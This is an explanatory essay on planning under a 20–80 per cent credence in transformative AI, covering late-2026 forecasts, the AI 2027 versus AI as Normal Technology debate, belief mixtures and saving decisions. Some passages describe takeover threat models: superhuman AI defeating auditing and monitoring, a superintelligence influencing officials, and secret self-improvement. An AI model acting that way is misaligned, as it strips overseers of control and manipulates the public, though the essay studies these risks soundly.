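# What to do when you think transformative AI may or may not come soon

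## What a middling credence in transformative AI is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress or replacing most human work. As of December 2026 it has not arrived, and well-informed people disagree by decades about when it will. Many of them see a real but far from certain chance that it will arrive within the lifetime of things they have to plan now, such as a doctorate, a grant programme, a data centre or a treaty.

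Two related terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds them. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a threshold based on social effect: AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He prefers it because people want most of their plans to produce results before the world changes that much, since plans that mature later are likely to be badly disrupted. The threshold is vague, and Ord compares it to the edge of a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can prepare for the cloud before they climb, even if they later disagree about whether they have entered it.

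A credence is the probability that a person or institution gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a 50 per cent credence in rain. AI forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, with some probability on 2027, some on 2028, and so on, and some on the distant future and on never. They usually quote the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not.

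A middling credence in transformative AI is a probability of roughly 20 to 80 per cent that it arrives within the period a decision covers. The definition includes a period because such a credence is always about arrival by some date.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Credences in this range are common, even among people known for expecting advanced AI very early or rather late. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that shortened its timelines sharply on 10 November. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which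 is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, the AI Futures Project had explicitly made its dates conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen has to account for a possible slowdown. A reader who accepts 50 per cent for the second milestone, but sees a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out before 2028, should have a credence of 40 per cent.

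Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They differed most over an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better systems, and the loop runs fast enough to yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability of this above 50 per cent and Erdil at 10 to 20 per cent. Erdil argued that the loop would have to continue for a very long way on a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed stock of data, and that the evidence does not yet justify much confidence that it can. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that either was high enough to call for a serious plan.

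The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates still, for a demanding milestone. It reports an April and May survey of a large panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of that before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

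The experts' three dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying each date's probability by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions. On these figures, the typical expert on the panel has a middling credence only for decisions that run for about thirteen years or more.

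The panel's dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. One small example comes from the panel's survey, in which respondents forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that any AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were between three and four hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Eighteen months of underestimates cannot settle whether 2050 is wrong, but they are a reason to give the panel's late dates less weight than the panel's size would suggest.

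Ord's own distribution lies between the panel's and the AI Futures Project's. Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). The median is 2038, and the 80 per cent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years.

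Other informed people hold middling credences even over very short periods. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the AI Futures Project's update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Some people no longer hold a middling credence, at least for decisions that run into the 2030s. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, though earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade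 away. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, concludes that a responsible sceptic about AI cannot dismiss the prospect of imminent superintelligence.

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because they concern different events. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher in its data centre while most offices still worked much as before. Mowshowitz points out that people use "timelines" to mean the time until a capability exists, until it affects the physical world, or until humans can no longer change the outcome, among other things. A household wondering about wages and a government worrying about loss of control should therefore start from different forecasts, even if they trust the same forecaster.

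### What a median date hides

Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it in early 2026, shows how much uncertainty a single year leaves out. Kokotajlo was estimating when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

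The most likely year comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. Transformative AI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it could be decades away, so the curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly in a long tail. Most of the probability can lie in that tail even though no single year in it looks likely. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential terms, giving 28 per cent to the current term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after that, and 24 per cent to everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one.

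*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the year for a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Forecasters' distributions also change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shifted to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months. By the November debate, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.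 The early-2026 distribution therefore no longer reflects Kokotajlo's opinion, but it still shows how a distribution works.

### One person, several credences

A distribution over arrival dates gives a single credence once someone specifies how long their decision lasts. Ord's figures are 10 per cent within 3 years, about 20 per cent within 5, 50 per cent within 12 and 90 per cent within 100. Estimating the values in between requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. A reasonable one is that, between two known points, equal ratios of time have equal probability, so arrival is as likely between 15 and 30 years from now as between 30 and 60. The table applies this assumption to Ord's figures and shows the results beside Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures.

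| Length of the decision, from early 2026 | Ord: transformative AI | Kokotajlo: AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | under 10% | 10% |
| 3 years | 10% | 28% |
| 10 years | a little over 40% | about 73% |
| 30 years | about 67% | a little over 90% |

Someone with Ord's distribution can reasonably treat transformative AI as unlikely when signing a three-year contract, as close to a coin toss when planning a ten-year research programme, and as more likely than not when choosing a thirty-year investment. The thirty-year figure is the least certain of the three. Drawing a straight line between the known points instead would lower it to 58 per cent, but either method puts it in the middling range, which Ord's distribution leaves only after about 60 years. In Kokotajlo's column, the credence is low at one year, middling at three and ten, and high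 at thirty.

Two people with the same timelines can therefore sound like a sceptic and a believer if one is planning a short project and the other a long one. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines has a similar origin. People who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world in a few years, while more conservative people answer that ten or twenty years is more likely, and both statements are true on Ord's distribution.

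### Acting on a probability

The standard way to act on a credence is to compare expected values. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Take a town below a volcano, an example that Ord also uses, and suppose a 20 per cent chance of an eruption next year. An evacuation plan costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of harm if the volcano erupts. With an eruption the town gains £19 million on balance, and without one it loses £1 million:

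0.2 × £19 million + 0.8 × (−£1 million) = £3 million.

The plan is worth having even though the town will probably never use it. It would be worth having at any risk above 5 per cent, so a mayor whose advisers disagree over whether the risk is 10 or 40 per cent doesn't need to settle the argument first. If the plan cost £5 million, it would be worth having only above 25 per cent, and the argument would matter a great deal.

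Calculations of this kind need a probability, and AI forecasters have reason to distrust theirs. The November update by Lifland and colleagues rested mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, of how fast Anthropic is advancing. They took the estimate to mean that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was under 4 per cent in the most aggressive version of their own model. Whether capable AI transforms the world also depends on politics, which is harder to forecast than technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that the technical predictions in an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo mostly held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not.

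Decision theorists call a situation deeply uncertain when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the value of the outcomes. Central banks have long dealt with such situations. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) describes two traditions in their work: scenarios, which are coherent stories without probabilities, and statistical distributions, which give probabilities but explain little about the economy. The paper proposes weighting the scenarios so that together they fit the distribution. AI forecasters also produce both scenarios and distributions, and some readers mistook the scenario in *AI 2027* for a distribution.

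Planners who distrust their probabilities can use tools other than expected value. A hedge is an action taken because it helps in futures where the rest of the plan does badly, such as an evacuation plan for a town that keeps building homes near a volcano. A robust policy does acceptably well in every plausible future, though it may not be the best in any of them. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. The town would gain this benefit by leasing land on the volcano's slope for a few years instead of selling it.

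Believers plan as though transformative AI will arrive in time to matter, and sceptics plan as though it will not, so each can prepare for a single future. A person with a middling credence has to prepare for both futures with the same money and working years, unless, as some critics hold, a middling credence is incoherent. How should that person's plans differ from the believer's and from the sceptic's?

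## Whether a middle position is coherent

The best-known case against a middle position comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI will change society about as gradually as electricity and the internet did. The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and many readers placed the two at opposite ends of a scale and looked for a sensible point between them.

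Narayanan and Kapoor warned against this in a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They regard each work as a coherent worldview, a set of mutually supporting assumptions about how AI affects society. People who combine parts of the two risk an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For the same reason, they expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong wholesale rather than slightly.

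Readers can take four different claims from this warning:

- No middle outcome is possible, so the future will look like one story or the other.
- Nobody can blend the two causal stories into a single consistent one.
- Nobody can coherently hold a 40 per cent credence in one story and 60 per cent in the other.
- Anyone who does divide their belief must still act as though one story were certain.

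Narayanan and Kapoor defend only a mild form of the claim about blending. The claim about credence and the claim about action are the most serious problems for someone with a middling credence, because if either were true, that person would have to plan as a believer or a sceptic does.

### The two worldviews

On the normal-technology view, an AI capability affects society only after researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rebuild their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity barely raised factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow this pattern however fast its capabilities improve. They also expect people to stay in control, since organisations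 choose what to deploy and can audit, monitor and restrict it. They think AI that improves its own design would make little difference to this, because most of the obstacles lie outside the AI.

In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside an AI company. Its systems automate coding, then the rest of AI research, and the scenario reaches superintelligence within a year. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a reply to the normal-technology essay, that the boldest adopters set the pace, however slowly hospitals and courts move. In his view, the only adopters that matter much are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, and once they had superintelligence, it could help them overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials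 to cut red tape. Alexander accepts that auditing and monitoring can control AI of roughly human ability. He expects them to fail against systems far more capable than people, so those systems would have to share their makers' goals.

The two sides also explain past delays differently. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers had to be cautious in each round of learning. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He attributes the delay to how little today's AI learns from each example, which he thinks researchers can improve.

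The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys measured different things, and each side chose the one that fitted its view.

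### How their predictions have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the prediction. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their 65 per cent estimate to about 75 per cent.

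Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November, AI's own contribution to the speed of AI progress, the measure most important to their worldview, was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That result is fragile because it depends on METR's uncertain estimate of progress at Anthropic. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

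Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer dated predictions, but one is easy to test. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, and they think good forecasters are already close to the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports results that are more consistent with a tie than with an AI win. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this comparison sets improving AI systems against human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024.

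Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) avoid the problem, because professional forecasters and AI systems competed in the same season. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in early 2026, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The prediction has held so far, but an AI that will stop at the human level and one that is about to pass it would both score about the same as the professionals at this point, so the next few tournaments will be a much harder test.

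The economy also looks normal. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising pay and employment even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures do little to show which worldview is right, because *AI 2027* also predicts an ordinary economy until AI can do nearly everything people do.

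The normal-technology side has changed its position on AI research. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates improving AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) made measuring progress towards it the first item on a new laboratory's research agenda. They still doubt it is near, because when they tested leading AI agents, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers the agents produced. Their doubt is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up researchers a great deal before it can replace them.

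Neither worldview has failed badly enough to reject, and the record so far gives little support to the idea that a worldview that is wrong about some things must be wrong about everything. *AI 2027 Tracker* compares 53 of the AI 2027 scenario's predictions with events up to April 2026. It shows that most of the capability predictions were running late, while those on safety, security and governance had fared better.

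### Whether anything lies between the two futures

Some argue that no middle outcome is possible because the technology would be so general. AI that could do all of a scientist's work could presumably also do the work of a lobbyist, a manager or a lawyer, so it is hard to believe that AI would make every scientific discovery while laws, jobs and politics stayed the same. This rules out one kind of middle outcome, but there are others.

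Feedback is a better reason to expect extremes. Suppose that each gain in AI capability speeds up research enough to bring a further gain *r* times as large. The total effect of one initial gain is then

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

When *r* is 0.5, the feedback doubles the initial gain, and when *r* is 0.9, it multiplies it by ten. When *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Someone who thought *r* was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 would give a 50 per cent chance to unlimited growth and a 25 per cent chance to a loop that less than doubles the initial gain. The remaining 25 per cent covers everything in between. Feedback therefore makes middle outcomes less likely, but still possible. Real loops also run into limits, such as the supply of computing power, that can stop an explosion partway.

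The future could also resemble the normal-technology story first and the *AI 2027* story later. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. A world in which AI spreads like electricity until 2036 and then begins to automate its own research would be consistent with that claim, and would differ from *AI 2027* mainly in timing.

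### When blending works and when it fails

Williams breaks the belief in imminent superintelligence into three parts: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. A person can accept one part and doubt the next. Each part is also a claim about both what will happen and how fast, so a person can agree about what will happen but expect it to take much longer.

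Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept this kind of blend. Their economic argument is that organisations are slow to change, and their safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They write in the guide that the two arguments overlap little, so it is coherent to accept one and reject the other. Thompson agrees with them about jobs but disagrees about danger. His position makes sense because a criminal can misuse AI without waiting for a large organisation to adopt it, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their Knight Institute reply to him.

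A middle position goes wrong when it keeps a conclusion but drops the assumption that supported it. Someone might expect superintelligence in 2028, from *AI 2027*, and add from *AI as Normal Technology* that its effects will take until 2060 because institutions are slow. But *AI as Normal Technology* treats superintelligence as either impossible or a confused idea, and it describes how institutions slow down tools that people control. The two sides disagree about whether institutions could slow down a superintelligence. The combined view might be true, but it needs its own argument.

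Averaging numbers can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone gives 40 per cent credence to a scenario in which transformative AI arrives in 2028 and 60 per cent to one in which it arrives in 2070. The weighted average is 2053, a year when nothing special happens in either scenario.

A less obvious mistake is to average the stories feature by feature. In a simplified version of *AI 2027*, AI companies automate AI research by 2030 and people lose control of AI. In a simplified version of the normal-technology story, neither happens. If someone gives the first story a probability of 40 per cent and the second 60 per cent, each feature has a probability of 40 per cent. If they then treat the features as independent and multiply their probabilities, they get the right-hand column below.

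| Future | Keeping the stories whole | Averaging each feature separately |
|---|---|---|
| Research automated, control lost | 40% | 16% |
| Research automated, control kept | 0% | 24% |
| Research not automated, control lost | 0% | 24% |
| Research not automated, control kept | 60% | 36% |

Nearly half the probability has moved to two futures that neither story describes, and the most dangerous combination now looks less than half as likely. Those two futures are possible, and someone may have good reasons to think that people could control automated research, but averaging does not provide any.

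Kapoor and colleagues place their new laboratory among people who take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the bottlenecks that slow it down. In medicine, for example, they expect that AI may well speed up drug discovery, leaving clinical trials as the bottleneck, and they want to study how to make trials faster. Many readers would call this a middle position. It is consistent because it explains how AI can be powerful and still be slowed by bottlenecks.

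### Dividing belief between the stories

A person who gives 40 per cent probability to the story in *AI 2027* and 60 per cent to the other story thinks the world is following one of the two, but does not know which. They do not expect a world that is 40 per cent like *AI 2027*.

The law of total probability turns this mixture into a credence about any particular event. You take the event's probability on each story, multiply it by your credence in that story, and add the results. Suppose the chance that AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2030 is 90 per cent if *AI 2027* is broadly right and 5 per cent if the normal-technology story is:

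0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, or 39 per cent.

The person can also allow for both stories being wrong. If they give 35 per cent to *AI 2027*, 50 per cent to normal technology and 15 per cent to something else, with a 40 per cent chance of automation in that last case, the overall chance of automation is 40 per cent.

Philosophers use the Dutch book argument to test whether credences like these are coherent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The test treats credences as prices. If you have a 40 per cent credence in a claim, £40 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true, and you should be as willing to sell at that price as to buy.

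Assume for simplicity that exactly one of the two stories is right, and that a ticket on a story pays £100 if that story is right. Someone with credences of 40 per cent in *AI 2027* and 50 per cent in normal technology would sell a ticket on the first for £40 and a ticket on the second for £50. They would collect £90 and pay out £100, losing £10 whichever story is right. With credences of 40 and 60 per cent, they would collect £100 and break even.

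People who divide their belief correctly but ignore what follows from it also fail the test. Suppose the person whose credences imply a 39 per cent chance of automated research treats it as 50 per cent instead, and pays £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if it happens. By their own numbers, a similar ticket on "*AI 2027* is right and research is automated" is worth £36, and one on "normal technology is right and research is automated" is worth £3. A bookmaker buys both from them for £39. If automation happens, they collect £100 on one ticket and pay out £100 on another. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. Either way, they lose the £11 difference between the £50 they paid for their ticket and the £39 they received for the other two.

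If a person's credences obey the rules of probability, no set of bets at prices they consider fair can lose them money in every possible outcome. Each bet has an expected value of zero by their own credences, so any set of these bets does too, whereas a set that always lost money would have a negative expected value. The 40/60 mixture obeys the rules because each story's probabilities do, and a weighted average of two sets of probabilities that obey the rules also obeys them.

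Credences of 1 and 99 per cent would also pass the test, so passing it does not make a credence accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's more serious objection, in the Knight Institute essay, is that nobody can ground the probability of an AI catastrophe in a record of similar events, as car insurers do, or in a precise model, as poker players do. Forecasters' estimates therefore often differ by orders of magnitude. Alexander answers that nuclear war is not so different. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an ordinary risk, although two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly chance of dying in a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason to use a wide range of probabilities and to prefer plans that work across it, but not to plan as if the probability were zero, since that requires more confidence than an estimate of 40 per cent does.

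Narayanan and Kapoor also reason with partial beliefs. In a footnote to the guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A mixture makes this kind of update exact. If a piece of evidence is twice as likely on *AI 2027* as on the normal-technology story, odds of 40 to 60 become 80 to 60, and the credence in *AI 2027* rises to 57 per cent. If the evidence is equally likely on both, the credence stays the same. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them moved towards the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this view predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so a weak product launch is hardly evidence for it.

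They offer their worldview as both a prediction and a prescription for how people should handle AI, and only the prediction can have a probability. Someone who gives the prediction 60 per cent still has to decide whether the advice is good, which depends on their own values and on what happens if the prediction fails.

### What the two teams agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

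Two of the points show how a person can divide their belief between the worldviews. Both teams define strong AGI roughly as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the result will not be normal at all if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. The teams therefore broadly agree about what happens in each case and mainly disagree about which is more likely. Someone who thinks strong AGI by 2035 is as likely as not can accept both points without contradiction.

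Both teams also want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They agree that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, and that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

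The two teams still disagree about how strong AGI could arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit how quickly it could develop, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, and its authors' median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The teams also disagree about safety after strong AGI, since only *AI 2027* expects other forms of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

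At least one agreement between the two teams has not lasted. Both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team barely agreed. Lifland and Kokotajlo now see a substantial chance of something very similar before 2028.

### From divided belief to action

A coherent credence would be of little use if people could act only as believers or sceptics. Thompson presents policymakers with such a choice. He can understand either a plan that treats AI as normal and lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one that treats AI as abnormal and stops companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

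Kapoor and Narayanan reply that government intervention comes in degrees. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. Testing models before release could score low on all three and still give defenders time to prepare, while a ban on publishing models would score much higher. A government with a 40 per cent credence can choose a measure in between.

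Some arguments favour committing everything to one option. If every extra pound does as much good as the last, a donor should give it all to the better cause. Some sceptics also challenge people who expect transformative AI soon to bet their savings on it. Both arguments depend on how gains and losses grow with the amount at stake, and neither requires treating a 40 per cent probability as zero or 100 per cent.

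Rounding an uncertain risk down to zero can do great harm. Alexander recalls early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and others dismissed a pandemic as too speculative to plan for. He argues that the second group treated uncertainty as proof of safety. He admits that some scares come to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that people weigh the risk with the best tools they have.

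The all-or-nothing claim is strongest where a policy that helps under one worldview does harm under the other. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list many "no regret" policies that should help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They separate these from policies that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting competition by releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. Limits on who may build powerful AI have the reverse problem. Governments could watch a handful of developers more easily than hundreds, which would help if superintelligence is coming. But the limits would also concentrate the market and leave many services exposed to the same flaw in a single model, which would do harm if AI is normal.

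Alexander thinks such conflicts are less common than this suggests. He believes that rules for the largest companies and treaties between countries would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. He describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75 per cent allies and 25 per cent opponents.

A government can coherently take both futures seriously and still adopt policies that cancel each other out, and such a compromise can be worse than either policy alone. For example, it might require licences for the most capable models while also paying for the release of open models that are almost as good. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and those widely available at a few months at most. The licences would therefore delay misuse by only a few months, while companies and their customers would bear the full cost of licensing.

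For now, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing open releases and similar policies cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government that thought transformative AI was moderately likely to come soon might do something similar, but changing course would not recall models people had already downloaded.

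## A household deciding how much to save and what to train for

A 35-year-old worker plans to retire at 67 and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. That is fairly sceptical, since the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's typical expert imply a chance of about 50 per cent by the same date, though for a different threshold. The worker doesn't work in AI or plan to influence it, but has to decide how much to save and whether to retrain. The examples below are analysis, not financial advice, and they leave out tax, family and existing savings.

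### Three futures for a saver

In a future of general abundance, AI makes everyone so well off that past savings hardly matter. Elon Musk expects this within a decade or two and concludes that people won't need to save for retirement (Pavithran 2026, *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*). Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, is also optimistic about AI but replies that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics.

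Savings are worthless in a catastrophe that leaves nobody to spend them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. He long ago stopped paying into his 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

In one possible future, AI does nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can, wages collapse, and the owners of companies, land and computing power grow richer. A family could then have only its savings to live on.

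Expecting abundance or catastrophe is a reason to save less, while expecting to lose wages is a reason to save more. Two people who both give transformative AI a 30 per cent chance can therefore reach opposite conclusions about their pensions, depending on how they divide that 30 per cent among these outcomes.

### How much to save

In the simplest case, the worker earns 100 now and nothing later, and savings earn no interest. Assume that wellbeing depends on the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount and an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If *q* is the chance that savings prove worthless, a worker who saves *s* has an expected wellbeing of

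ln(100 − *s*) + (1 − *q*) ln(*s*).

The best choice is the one where the last pound does as much good spent as saved:

1/(100 − *s*) = (1 − *q*)/*s*, which gives *s* = 100(1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*).

The worker should save 50 if *q* is zero, about 41 if it is 30 per cent and 33 if it is 50 per cent. Saving falls slowly because the worker would have nothing else to live on if money still mattered. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked users of the forum LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One replied that a person with an 80 per cent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 per cent. Under the formula, a worker who thought savings had an 80 per cent chance of proving worthless would still save 17.

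This worker has no later wages to lose, so the model needs a later income before it can include the lost-wages future. Suppose the worker will earn 50 later if AI stays ordinary and nothing if wages collapse. If *n* is the chance of the ordinary future and *w* the chance of lost wages, the best saving satisfies

1/(100 − *s*) = *n*/(*s* + 50) + *w*/*s*.

| Chance of lost wages | Chance that savings prove worthless | Best saving out of 100 |
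|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25 |
| 0% | 30% | 12 |
| 5% | 25% | 20 |
| 10% | 20% | 25 |
| 20% | 10% | 32 |
| 30% | 0% | 38 |

A worker who divides the 30 per cent equally among abundance, lost wages and catastrophe should save 25, the same as someone who rules out transformative AI. With 25 saved, the worker would later spend 75 in the ordinary future but only 25 if wages collapsed, so an extra pound would be worth three times as much in the second case. Each percentage point of probability given to lost wages therefore offsets two points given to abundance or catastrophe.

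Higher returns on savings in the lost-wages future would not change these answers. If savings doubled in value there, each pound saved would buy twice as much, but the worker would need it half as badly. Government support would affect how much the worker saves. With a benefit of 20 for people who lose their wages, a worker using the equal three-way split would save 20 instead of 25.

Soares's choice also makes sense in this model. If the only alternative to the ordinary future is one where savings are worthless, the best saving falls to zero once the chance of worthless savings reaches 50 per cent. But moving just 5 percentage points of probability from the ordinary future to one where wages are lost would raise the best saving to 12.

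Many people can't say how their 30 per cent divides between futures where savings are worthless and futures where they lose wages. For them, saving 25 is a robust choice. If the whole 30 per cent belongs to futures where savings are worthless, saving 25 instead of 12 does as much harm as a 3 per cent cut in current spending. If it all belongs to futures with lost wages, saving 25 instead of 38 does as much harm as a 5 per cent cut. Saving 12 when 38 was needed is as harmful as a 22 per cent cut, and saving 38 when 12 was needed is as harmful as a 10 per cent cut.

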